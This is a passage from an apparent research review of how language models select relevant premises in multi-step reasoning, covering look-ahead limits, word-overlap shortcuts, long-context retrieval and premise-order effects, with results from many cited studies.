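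The errors also suggest that models trace back from the target and stop too soon. The researchers trained models on branches of one length and tested them on longer ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, 95% of the wrong answers were points on the correct branch, but too far along it. This fits the first half of the explanation by Aoki and colleagues, that models stop tracing too soon. The experiment can't test the second half, that models then turn to surface cues, because its networks contain no such cues. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports a similar limit in models' internal states, which generally carry little information about later steps.

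The limit is much less severe when a model writes the search down. Xu and colleagues also trained models to write out the path backwards from the target, and these models solved branches of 20 steps, the longest tried, after only 20 rounds of training updates. A reasoning model can do something similar in its chain of thought before it answers, so the GPT-4 results may be a poor guide to how such a model chooses.

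To separate look-ahead from word matching, researchers could add a sentence such as "Judy has 4 more pencils than Judy's son". This links Judy's son, the wrong candidate, to Judy as closely as Bob is linked to her, but gives no information about her apples. They could also extend every branch to the same length, as Xu and colleagues did, so that no candidate is a dead end. A model that looks ahead when the answer is near should still choose Bob, while a model that matches names should choose Judy's son about as often as it chooses distractors further from the answer.

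The experiment should also use chains of different lengths. In the original, a model two steps from the answer had always seen three correct steps, while a model four steps away had seen only one. The extra steps may have helped by showing the model what a good solution looks like. Comparing five-step and eight-step problems with the same number of completed steps, for example, would show whether the distance to the answer itself matters.

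### Valid steps in the wrong direction

Two years before this experiment, *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, by Abulhair Saparov and He He, found a related weakness in how models solve logic puzzles. The researchers built a dataset called PrOntoQA, in which a program generates each puzzle from formal logic. The sentences are regular enough that another program can translate a model's chain of thought back into logic and check every step.

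One of their examples is about Fae, a cat. The puzzle states that cats are carnivores, carnivores are not herbivorous, and carnivores are mammals, and it gives further facts about mammals. The model has to decide whether the statement "Fae is not herbivorous" is true. The correct proof goes from cat to carnivore and from carnivore to not herbivorous.

Saparov and He classify each step in three ways. A step is valid if it follows from what the model already knows, and atomic if it needs only one application of a rule. It is misleading if it starts from the correct proof but reaches a conclusion outside it:

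| Already established | Next step | Valid? | Atomic? | Misleading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fae is a cat | Fae is a carnivore | yes | yes | no |
| Fae is a cat | Fae is not herbivorous | yes | no, it skips "carnivore" | no |
| Fae is a carnivore | Fae is a mammal | yes | yes | yes |
| Fae is a carnivore | Every carnivore is a cat | no | – | – |

Concluding that Fae is a mammal is the equivalent of working out how many apples Judy's mother has.

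The researchers tested several versions of GPT-3 and InstructGPT on 400 puzzles in each setting, with eight worked examples in each prompt. Most puzzles used invented words such as "wumpus" so that the models couldn't rely on learned facts about real animals. Only the largest and newest InstructGPT model performed better than chance, and the main results are about this model.

On puzzles that needed five steps and used invented words, 93.2% of the model's steps were valid under the rules in the worked examples. Another 2.4% were valid under an additional rule, and 5.9% were invalid. These figures add up to 101.5%, so at least one must be slightly wrong. The paper also gives 93.2% as the share of steps that were valid, atomic and correct, but the two shares can't be equal if the model took any misleading steps. Despite these discrepancies, the great majority of steps were logically sound.

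Whole proofs were much less reliable. In the hardest setting, with five steps and the premises in the reverse of the order needed, only 54.5% of proofs were correct. The first error was usually a misleading step in larger models, but more often an invalid or skipped step in smaller ones. The larger models were therefore better at logic but still had trouble choosing the next step.

InstructGPT's chances of recovering from a wrong turn generally fell the longer it stayed off the correct path. The researchers tried two ways to help it. Sampling 40 solutions for each puzzle and choosing the proof to which the model gave the highest total probability produced 56% correct proofs. Including worked examples that took wrong turns and then backtracked produced 55%. Each test used only 100 puzzles, so the margin of error is about 10 percentage points and the tests could have missed a moderate improvement.

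Saparov and He don't report how errors vary with the distance to the answer, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the pattern found by Aoki and colleagues. But in both of the failed proofs they print from this setting, the model goes wrong when it is one step from the answer. In one, the question is whether Alex is hot. InstructGPT correctly works out that Alex is a dumpus, and the puzzle states that dumpuses are not hot. This premise would settle the question, and it shares the word "hot" with it, but the model instead uses the premise that dumpuses are vumpuses and continues from there. It makes the same kind of mistake in the other proof, where the question is whether Polly is angry.

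The model may have been continuing a pattern, since most steps in these proofs go from one kind of creature to the next. Two examples are too few to estimate how common this is, but they show that a model can miss the needed premise even when the answer is one step away and word matching would have found it.

Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, gave reasoning models much longer puzzles of the same kind and asked only for the next step. They measured difficulty by how many rounds of searching outwards from the start it takes to tell which first step is right. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 did well on short searches, but their accuracy began to collapse somewhere between 10 and 64 rounds. At 300 and 512 rounds, o3 did about as well as guessing. Each combination of search length and number of options had only 10 puzzles, so the exact point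 of collapse is uncertain.

Written reasoning therefore lets these models look further ahead, but only up to a limit. Beyond it, they may fail for reasons that have little to do with surface cues. Rameshkumar and colleagues read 20 chains of thought in which DeepSeek-R1 had wrongly concluded that no path existed in a very long network problem. In 15 of them, it had missed a clearly listed connection in the middle of the path. In the other five, it had missed one of the options at the start. Its later steps were consistent with what it had found, so one oversight was enough to rule out the correct path.

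### Mistakes at the start of a long chain of thought

A wrong first choice matters less if the model can detect the error and backtrack, as reasoning models often do. Several studies have tested how well backtracking works by looking at how a model's first steps affect its final answer.

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, studied two small reasoning models on competition mathematics. They counted everything up to the first "Alternatively" as the first step and made the model answer from that step alone. When this early answer was wrong, the accuracy of the final answer was 40% lower on average. Hard questions make both answers more likely to be wrong, which could explain part of this gap, but a gap of 33% to 43% remained when the researchers grouped questions by difficulty.

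They also took the summary of a correct solution, changed its result by 1 or 10, and put this text at the start of the model's reasoning. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was 94.8% with the correct version and 28.5% with the altered one. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 71.4% to 37.0%. This shows that the altered text caused the errors. But the text was a nearly complete solution, so the experiment is better evidence that models rely on finished work than that their first choice of premise determines the outcome.

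More realistic openings had a smaller effect on most models. Liao and colleagues collected 53 questions, each with a flawed opening from which two DeepSeek models had failed to recover. Most of the eight models they tested scored 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points lower with these openings than when starting from scratch, but the largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, scored no lower.

*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) found a larger effect with a similar method. The researchers took the first 15% of each wrong solution to competition problems and had the same model continue it. Accuracy was nearly 20 percentage points lower than when the model started from scratch. They used only ten wrong solutions for each model, so a few unusually bad openings could have affected the result.

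Larger models don't always recover better from unhelpful text in their reasoning. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted the beginning of a solution to a completely different question into models' reasoning. Most models could recognise such text as irrelevant when asked, but tended to continue with it when it appeared in their own reasoning. With short passages, the larger models in three families did worse than the smaller ones. This may not contradict the good result for Qwen3-235B-A22B, because its flawed openings at least concerned the right question.

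Wrong answers often contain an early mistake followed by reasonable steps. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) classified 89% of 484 wrong answers to mathematics problems this way. The share was lowest for the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, at 80%. These percentages cover only wrong answers, so they don't measure how often models make an early mistake and then correct it.

This evidence about the effects of early mistakes doesn't show that models make most of their mistakes early, which is closer to what Aoki and colleagues claim. *The First Few Tokens Are All You Need* (2025) suggests the opposite. It sampled many solutions to the same problem and found that the opening steps were usually very similar, and that correct and incorrect solutions diverged mainly in later steps. However, it used ordinary mathematics problems, where the opening may only restate the question or set up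 an equation, whereas in Aoki and colleagues' problems a distractor competes with the needed premise from early on.

The size of a "step" also differs widely. The flawed openings that Liao and colleagues used averaged 1,355 tokens (words or parts of words), long enough to contain dozens of choices between premises. According to *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), changing just the first few tokens can move a model from a direct style of reasoning to one with frequent backtracking, which can change its accuracy considerably. An opening can therefore affect accuracy for reasons other than a wrong choice of fact.

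Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, isolated the effect of the first choice. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer questions by moving through a network of facts one link at a time. Some links were traps that looked best at the first step but led away from the answer. Choosing the best-looking link at each step often led into a trap on the first move, while a method that checked a few steps ahead avoided many of them. When the researchers forced the correct first move, the methods performed equally well, and when they forced a trap, all of them failed.

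This is good evidence that one early choice can decide the outcome. But the researchers' procedure made the model choose the best-looking link, so the experiment shows the harm short-sighted selection does without measuring how often a model selects this way when it reasons freely. Developers may be able to reduce this harm. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes a method that starts training attempts from the openings of failed solutions, so that the model practises recovering from them.

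### How people plan ahead

Aoki and colleagues call the models' behavior somewhat human-like. They cite research showing that people often try a shallow solution first and switch to more careful reasoning when it fails or a better idea comes up. Their experiment doesn't reproduce this process, because the researchers supplied the correct steps and the model never saw one of its own shortcuts fail. The models resemble people only in using shortcuts more at the beginning.

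People can plan only a limited number of moves ahead. *Approximate planning in spatial search* describes studies of the Tower of London, a puzzle in which people stack disks in a certain order in as few moves as possible. The more moves ahead they need to plan, the further they fall short of the best solution. In chess, classic studies found that top players look ahead 3.6 to 5.4 moves on average and 6.8 to 9.1 at most, although another study put the average for grandmasters at 13.8. These numbers look similar to the five to seven steps GPT-5.4 managed without written reasoning, but a chess move isn't comparable to a link between two points because it involves many possible replies.

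Limited planning depth doesn't mean that people plan less when a goal is further away. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, tested this with a phone game. Players had 60 seconds to draw a path through all the gems on a grid without visiting any point twice. Going to the nearest gem each time solved some puzzles but led to a dead end in others, where players had to plan between two and eight gems ahead.

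Eluchans and colleagues compared each player's path before the first correction with the paths of eight computer planners, which looked between one and eight gems ahead. The planner that looked just far enough ahead to solve the puzzle usually matched people best. People therefore planned further when the problem required it, though they solved fewer of the puzzles that needed deeper plans. The analysis covered only the 65 of 160 participants who had attempted at least 80 of the 90 puzzles, and they may have been unusually persistent.

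Aoki and colleagues couldn't test for this kind of adjustment, because all the problems in their second experiment had the same length and structure. They would need to compare problems where the first premise that fits is good enough with problems where it leads to a dead end. If a model's early choices were equally short-sighted in both kinds of problem, the model would differ from the people in the gem game, who looked further ahead when they had to.

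## Relevant facts that share no words with the question

A model that relies on words shared with the question can use a fact it doesn't need, as happened with the distractors about James's mother. It can also overlook a fact it needs because that fact shares no words with the question. By 2017, researchers were documenting the use of irrelevant sentences in systems that answered questions about short passages, but clean tests for overlooked facts took longer to build.

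### Misleading sentences in reading passages

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a sentence to the end of passages from SQuAD. In one passage, John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. When asked for the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a system called BiDAF answered "John Elway". After the researchers added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", BiDAF answered "Jeff Dean".

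A program wrote these sentences from the questions. It swapped names and numbers for similar ones and some words for their opposites, made up an answer of the right type, and turned the result into a statement. Crowd workers corrected the grammar and removed sentences that conflicted with the correct answer. For each question, the main test used whichever of up to five versions lowered the system's score the most.

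The researchers scored answers by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that gives partial credit for answers sharing words with the correct one. Across 16 systems, the average fell from 75.4 to 36.4. The lower figure uses the worst of five sentences, which exaggerates the problem somewhat. With one sentence chosen at random, the average still fell to about 47, while people's scores fell from 92.6 to 89.2.

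When one of the four systems Jia and Liang studied most closely switched from a right answer to a wrong one, it took the wrong answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. To see how much the question's own words contributed, they also added ten-word strings of gibberish, which a search program assembled to lower the systems' scores as much as possible. The four systems averaged 6.7 when the program could use words from the question and 46.1 when it could use only common English words. Question words therefore caused a lot of the drop in scores, though meaningless strings of common words also lowered them.

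Word matching could also protect BiDAF, which was more likely to keep its right answer despite the added sentence when the question repeated a phrase from the original passage. The question and passage shared a four-word phrase in 41.5% of the cases where BiDAF stayed right and 21.0% of those where it became wrong.

Jia and Liang then retrained BiDAF on passages with added sentences, and its score on the main test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and used different made-up answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned new shortcuts, ignoring the last sentence and rejecting "Jeff Dean" and the other stock answers.

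### Same words, different meaning

In SQuAD, the misleading sentence appears alongside a correct one. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* tested word matching without a correct alternative. Its test set, HANS, consists of sentence pairs, and a system has to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first. "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor", but every word of the second sentence appears in the first. A system that relies on matching words will wrongly judge that the second follows.

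HANS has 30,000 pairs, and word matching gives the right answer for exactly half of them. Some pairs test narrower versions of word matching. In one version, the second sentence appears as an unbroken string within the first, as "the actor danced" does in "The doctor near the actor danced". In another, it is a complete clause of the first, as "the artist slept" is in "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

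The researchers tested four systems trained on MNLI, including BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. All four were almost always right when word matching gave the correct answer. When it didn't, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the systems were consistently giving the answer that word matching predicts. BERT scored 0% when the two sentences swapped who did what to whom, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It scored 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor".

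MNLI contains only 261 examples that contradict word matching. In 133 of them, the first sentence contains a negation and the second doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A system can get these right by learning a separate rule about "not" while still matching words everywhere else. The training data doesn't fully explain why systems match words, because SPINN, which processes sentences according to their grammatical structure, did better than two of the other systems on some types of pair after training on the same data.

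### Bigger models and longer training

*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* turned this contrast into a measure of reliance on word overlap. All the test items have high overlap, which points to the right answer in half of them and the wrong answer in the other half. Reliance is the accuracy on the helpful half minus the accuracy on the misleading half. A system that always follows overlap scores 100, and one that does equally well on both halves scores 0.

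The researchers trained each model on MNLI six times, measured it after one pass through the data and again after six, and reported the median. These are the results on the word-overlap part of HANS:

| Model | Passes through the data | Accuracy when overlap helps | Accuracy when overlap misleads | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 97.3% | 3.6% | 93.7 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 62.0% | 43.5% | 18.5 |
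| BERT-large | 1 | 91.1% | 27.6% | 63.5 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 82.6% | 68.0% | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 99.4% | 9.7% | 89.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 98.0% | 76.8% | 21.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 99.8% | 81.4% | 18.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 99.6% | 92.4% | 7.2 |

The paper gives the last figure as 4.2, but the two accuracies differ by 7.2.

Larger models and models that trained for longer relied less on word overlap, but ordinary test scores barely reflected this. When BERT-large trained for six passes over the training data instead of one, its reliance on overlap fell by almost 49 points, while its accuracy on standard MNLI questions rose by about one point, from 84.9% to 85.8%.

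A model with low reliance on the shortcut may still not understand the sentences. BERT-base's reliance fell by 75 points with longer training, but much of the drop came from doing worse on the helpful half. Its accuracy across both halves rose only from about 50% to 53%, hardly better than guessing, so it had mostly dropped the shortcut without learning a better method. RoBERTa-large, by contrast, reached 96%.

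The improvement also depended on the task. One test asked whether two questions mean the same thing. Some pairs were misleading because they shared words but differed in meaning, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" After six training passes, RoBERTa-large was right about only 23.9% of these pairs, and its reliance on shared words (70.9) was slightly higher than that of the smaller RoBERTa-base (68.2). In a third test, models had to decide whether a passage answers a question. The larger version of ELECTRA relied on shared words about half as much as the smaller one, but longer training made almost no difference.

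Because every item in these tests has high overlap, the measure shows only whether a model relies too much on matching words. To test whether a model misses relevant facts that share no words with the question, researchers need items whose answers depend on such facts.

### Questions that need a linking fact

Multi-hop questions should provide relevant facts that share no words with the question. One question in HotpotQA, a large collection of questions based on Wikipedia articles, asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects. One paragraph identifies the animal as the bonobo, and another gives its former name, the pygmy chimpanzee.

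The question and the first paragraph share the word "Lomako", so matching words is enough to find that paragraph. The answer is in a paragraph about bonobos, which the question doesn't mention. A solver should have to read about the reserve before it knows to look for "bonobo". As in the apples problem, the question's words alone don't lead to every needed fact.

But a HotpotQA question that looks multi-hop may not require both paragraphs. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a version of BERT that read each paragraph separately and so couldn't link facts across paragraphs. It still scored 67.1 F1, close to the 69.8 scored by the best multi-hop system of the time. Only one of the ten paragraphs supplied with the bonobo question was about an animal, so the model could have found the answer without knowing which animal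 the reserve protects.

People could skip the linking fact as well. On a sample of 200 questions that connect two paragraphs through a shared person, place or thing, graduate students scored 87.4 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 when the researchers removed one of the two needed paragraphs. Min and colleagues then classified 100 questions of this type by hand:

| What a solver needs to answer the question | Share of questions |
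|---|---|
| Both paragraphs | 27% |
| One paragraph, because the distractors are too weak | 35% |
| One paragraph, because part of the question is redundant | 26% |
| One paragraph, because the question asks for a single fact | 8% |
| Unclear, because the recorded answer is wrong or ambiguous | 4% |

The distractors are probably weak because the dataset's creators chose them with a search method that ranks paragraphs by the words they share with the question. For the bonobo question, such a search favors paragraphs about reserves and habitats, whereas a good distractor would describe another animal whose name has changed.

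Min and colleagues tried to stop models from answering without linking paragraphs by choosing distractors that their single-paragraph model rated as likely to contain the answer. The model's score fell from 67.1 to 46.8, but recovered to 60.1 after they retrained it on similar distractors. It could still use clues that made linking the paragraphs unnecessary.

The model did much worse when its paragraphs came from a search of Wikipedia. With 500 paragraphs selected by word overlap, it scored 39.1. Adding the two needed paragraphs to these 500 raised the score to 53.1, so the search had often missed at least one of them. In the bonobo example, the search missed a paragraph about bonobos because the question contains no related term. The 14-point gain is direct evidence that matching words can leave out needed facts, but a simple search program did the matching, and the language model never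 saw the missing paragraphs.

In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) estimated that newer models could still earn most of their points on HotpotQA by looking at each needed fact in isolation. XLNet, a stronger model than BERT, scored 72, and only an estimated 18 of those points required it to combine facts.

The same group then built MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions are harder to answer without linking facts. They chained simple questions so that each depends on the previous answer, and removed chains in which a model could answer a later question without that earlier answer. They chose distractors to suit each step as well as the whole question. A model that couldn't link facts scored about 30 points lower on MuSiQue than on earlier datasets. This fixes much of the problem that Min and colleagues found, but we still can't tell from a wrong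 answer whether a model failed to find a fact or failed to combine it with another.

### Hiding a fact in a long text

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether a model can find the relevant fact. It adapts the "needle in a haystack" test, in which researchers hide one relevant sentence (the needle) in a long irrelevant text and ask a question about it. In most versions, the question repeats words from the needle, so a model can find the sentence by matching them. NoLiMa removes nearly all of these matches.

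One needle is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House," and the question is which character has been to Dresden. A model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden, because nothing in the question's wording points to the sentence about Yuki. A harder version asks who has been to the state of Saxony, so the model must also know that Dresden is in Saxony.

The surrounding text consists of excerpts from books, from which the researchers removed passages that could suggest another answer. They paired 58 questions with needles and placed each needle at 26 positions in five different texts, which gave 7,540 tests for each text length. They measured length in tokens. These are some of the results:

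| Accuracy by text length | Short texts | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 95.7% | 89.2% | 81.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3% | 81.5% | 72.1% | 59.5% | 42.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6% | 75.4% | 63.9% | 55.5% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6% | 77.6% | 61.7% | 45.7% | 29.8% |

All of these models could accept at least 128,000 tokens, four times the length of the longest text in the table. Their high scores on short texts show that they could usually recall where the opera house is and make the inference. They did worse on longer texts even though the question and the needle were the same.

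Length alone might have caused this, so Modarressi and colleagues also asked questions that repeated the needle's wording, such as who lives next to the Semper Opera House. Llama 3.3 70B answered these nearly perfectly in texts of 32,000 tokens, so it could find a sentence in a text that long when the words matched. These questions also require less reasoning, but the short-text scores suggest that the reasoning was rarely the obstacle.

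In another test, the researchers kept the original question but added an irrelevant sentence about a newspaper article on Dresden, which shares the question's key word. Without this sentence, GPT-4o kept at least 85% of its short-text accuracy in texts of up to 8,000 tokens; with it, only up to 1,000. The test combines both effects of word overlap, because the model must find a sentence with no matching word and ignore one that has a match. Matching words are so much easier to find because of attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier parts of a text.

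Reasoning before answering helped, but accuracy still fell on long texts. On the ten hardest pairs of question and needle, OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, scored 99.9% on short texts and 31.1% at 32,000 tokens. A model can produce the missing words in its chain of thought, for instance by listing buildings in Dresden, but it has to think of the Semper Opera House among many possible connections.

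### Newer models on the same kind of test

Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, ran an adapted version of NoLiMa on newer models and much longer texts. One needle reads "Then Stuart mentioned that he has been vegan for years." The easier question asks which character cannot eat fish-based meals, and the harder one asks who cannot eat brandade, a dish made with salted fish. The other needles are about a character who has to avoid milk, and the harder question for those is about cappuccino.

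Each model answered 16 versions of each question at each length. These are the numbers it got right when the researchers asked only for the answer:

| Correct answers out of 16 | Easier question, 10,000 characters | Easier question, 500,000 characters | Harder question, 10,000 characters | Harder question, 500,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 12 | 14 | 6 |
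| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 16 | 11 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

At a million characters, which is more than 200,000 tokens for some models, GPT-5 answered all 16 easier questions and 15 of the harder ones correctly, so the problem has nearly disappeared for this model on these items. Sonnet 4.5's correct answers to the harder questions fell by more than half as the text grew. GLM-5.2, a newer Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, fell from 10 correct answers at 10,000 characters to 4 at a million.

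Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, did no better on the harder question in the shortest text than in one 50 times as long, so its errors probably had little to do with searching the text. It may have found the sentence about Stuart but failed to connect it with brandade.

The adapted test is easier than the original in at least one respect. GPT-4o scored 14 out of 16 on the harder question at 500,000 characters (roughly 100,000 tokens), but only 69.7% on the full NoLiMa at 32,000 tokens. Banerjee and colleagues used only two of the original groups of needles, both about food, and these may be easy ones. GPT-5's results therefore don't show that it would do as well on the complete test. Each cell also has only 16 cases, so a difference of one or two answers means little. The paper evaluates two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but only on other tasks.

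A test by Banerjee and colleagues suggests that linking two facts isn't what makes these questions hard for Sonnet 4.5. They hid two short facts among thousands of unrelated ones and asked questions that required both. Sonnet 4.5 answered between 93% and 100% of these questions correctly in texts of up to 700,000 characters. The irrelevant facts shared little wording with the needed ones, which made the needed ones easier to pick out. The model also didn't have to supply a link from its own knowledge, so wording isn't the only difference between the two tests.

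Small models still do badly on NoLiMa. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B's from 30.6% to 4.0%. On another long-text question-answering task, both models stayed above 75% at 32,000 tokens. The paper's method, which uses the question to adjust how a model represents the positions of words, raised NoLiMa accuracy at 32,000 tokens to 29.1% for Qwen2.5-7B but only to 8.3% for Qwen3-4B.

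### Which facts the models cite

Banerjee and colleagues also asked models to cite the lines that supported their answers, which helps distinguish a missed fact from a failed inference. In one version they added the linking fact to the text, so that a model no longer had to know, for example, that brandade contains fish. A complete answer cites both this fact and the one about the character.

OpenAI's o3-mini cited the linking fact in 88.4% of cases and the fact about the character in only 54.9%. Word matching would produce this gap, because the linking fact has to mention the food in the question and the fact about the character doesn't. But the fact about the character was always in the middle of the text, while the linking fact was sometimes at the beginning or end. Models often use information in the middle less reliably, so position could also explain the gap.

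Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite pattern, citing the fact about the character in 64.6% of cases and the linking fact in 21.4%. It may have left out the linking fact because it relied on what it already knew about the food, so a missing citation doesn't prove that a model overlooked the fact. GPT-5 cited each of the two facts more than 95% of the time.

Asking for citations also changed the answers. On the harder question at 500,000 characters, Gemini 3 Flash went from 11 correct answers to 16, while GPT-4o went from 14 to 10. Having to cite evidence seems to help some models find or use it, but it doesn't help all of them.

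### When a search program selects the facts

In many applications, a search program chooses a few passages from a large collection and the language model reads only those. The program usually ranks passages by how similar they are in meaning to the question, using numerical representations called embeddings. This is more flexible than counting shared words, but it can still miss a needed fact that doesn't resemble the question.

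Banerjee and colleagues measured this with questions that each required two to four facts from news articles. The ten highest-ranked passages contained at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions, but all the needed facts for only 19%. On the NoLiMa texts, the search had to return about a fifth of the text to find the evidence for the harder questions. That was about 1,900 characters when the text had 10,000, and more than 202,000 when it had a million.

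They also tested restoring the missing words. In a collection of questions about research papers, each question identifies the paper by an author's surname or a few words from its title, but the paragraph with the answer may mention neither. The researchers added the paper's title to every paragraph before the search program indexed it, but didn't change the text that the language model read. The share of questions for which the search found all the needed evidence in its top ten results rose from 43.5% to 61.0%. Answers improved for all five models they tested, including GPT-5, whose score on answerable questions rose from 0.47 to 0.61 out of 1. GPT-5 scored 0.76 when it was given several complete papers, including the right one.

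## The same premises in a different order

The apples problem has the same answer whichever sentence comes first. A change of order can still affect a model, and researchers have studied at least three such effects:

- A model may prefer early premises, as GPT-3.5 did in some of the tests by Aoki and colleagues.
- A model may overlook premises in the middle of a long text. It could miss the sentence about Walter if that sentence stood halfway through a book.
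- A model may do best when the premises follow the order of the solution. Peggy, Walter, Judy would then be easier than Judy, Walter, Peggy, even in a short problem with no distractors.

People discussing "position bias" often confuse these effects. The first two depend on where a single premise appears in the text, while the last depends on the order of the premises relative to each other.

### Facts in the middle of a long text

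*Lost in the Middle: How Language Models Use Long Contexts* (Liu et al., 2024) found that models did best when the relevant information was at the beginning or end of a long input and worst when it was in the middle. This matters for multi-hop problems because the whole chain fails if a model overlooks one link (*Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, 2026).

In large models, the effect is now small on texts of moderate length. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document between five positions. They asked 500 questions in each language and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions. In English, the gap was 2.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model they tested. A gap of 2.1 points is about ten questions, and chance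 alone would produce some gap because the measure compares the highest and lowest of five scores.

The gap can be larger in other languages. DeepSeek-V4's was 2.7 points in English and 6.2 in Arabic. These models answered without a long chain of thought. Li and colleagues conclude that position has almost no effect on reasoning models, and *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* also found that a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B-Think, was more robust.

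The prompt can create a position effect too. Li and colleagues also moved the correct option in multiple-choice questions through positions A to D. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy varied by 1.6 points without worked examples, by 10.1 points with five examples, and by 1.0 point when the examples included reasoning. Llama 2 showed a similar sensitivity to examples in the experiment by Aoki and colleagues.

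Newer models can still do worse when a whole problem is in the middle of a text. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed GSM8K problems in filler text and tested nine models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In texts of about 8,000 tokens, adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought every model within 4 points of its accuracy when the problem appeared only at the end. At 64,000 tokens, two of the four models examined were still 10 and 12 points below their end-only accuracy. Each condition had only 50 problems, so 4 points is two problems. The models also had to find the question, so this is weaker evidence about how they choose between facts once they know what to look for.

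Models may neglect the middle because of how they are trained. According to *Lost in the Middle* (2025), a later paper than Liu and colleagues' similarly titled one, training on tasks that require recall over long distances makes models favor the beginning, while training on tasks that mostly require recent information makes them favor the end. Models trained on both kinds neglect the middle, even though they haven't lost the information there.

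### Measuring the distance from proof order

The main evidence that models do better when premises appear in the order the solution uses them comes from *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, by Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024). They generated logic puzzles from facts such as "Alice is fum" and rules such as "If fum, then wozz". Some rules had two or three conditions. The model had to prove a statement about Alice and indicate at each step whether it was using a fact or a rule.

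Every statement was provable, so a model could have scored 100% by always answering "true". To prevent this, the researchers counted an answer as correct only if the entire proof was valid.

They measured order with Kendall's tau (τ), which compares two orderings pair by pair. For each pair of rules, one checks whether the rule that the proof uses first also comes first in the problem:

τ = (pairs in proof order − pairs in reverse order) / all pairs

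Suppose a proof uses four rules, numbered 1 to 4 in the order it needs them. They form six pairs:

| Order in the problem | Pairs in proof order | Pairs in reverse order | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3, 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3, 1, 4, 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 6 | −1 |

In the third row, rule 1 still comes before rules 2 and 4, and rule 3 before rule 4, but the other three pairs have switched. When τ is near 0, the order of the rules in the problem gives almost no information about their order in the proof. At −1, the list starts with the rule that yields the conclusion, which suits a solver that works backwards from the question.

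Chen and colleagues created 200 problems for each number of needed rules from 4 to 12. Each problem came in five orders (τ of 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1), each with 0, 5 and 10 distracting rules, for 27,000 versions in total. They tested four models that predate the first reasoning models, at temperature zero and without worked examples.

### What happened when the order changed

These are the results for 12 needed rules and no distracting ones:

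| Correct proofs | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 | τ = −0.5 | τ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 84.5% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 74.5% | 65.5% | 59.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

All four models did best in proof order, and the differences are too large to be due to chance. GPT-4-turbo proved 41 fewer of the 200 statements at τ = 0.5 than in proof order, and PaLM 2-L proved 61 fewer in reverse order. The problems contained no distractors, so the models only had to decide which rule to use next.

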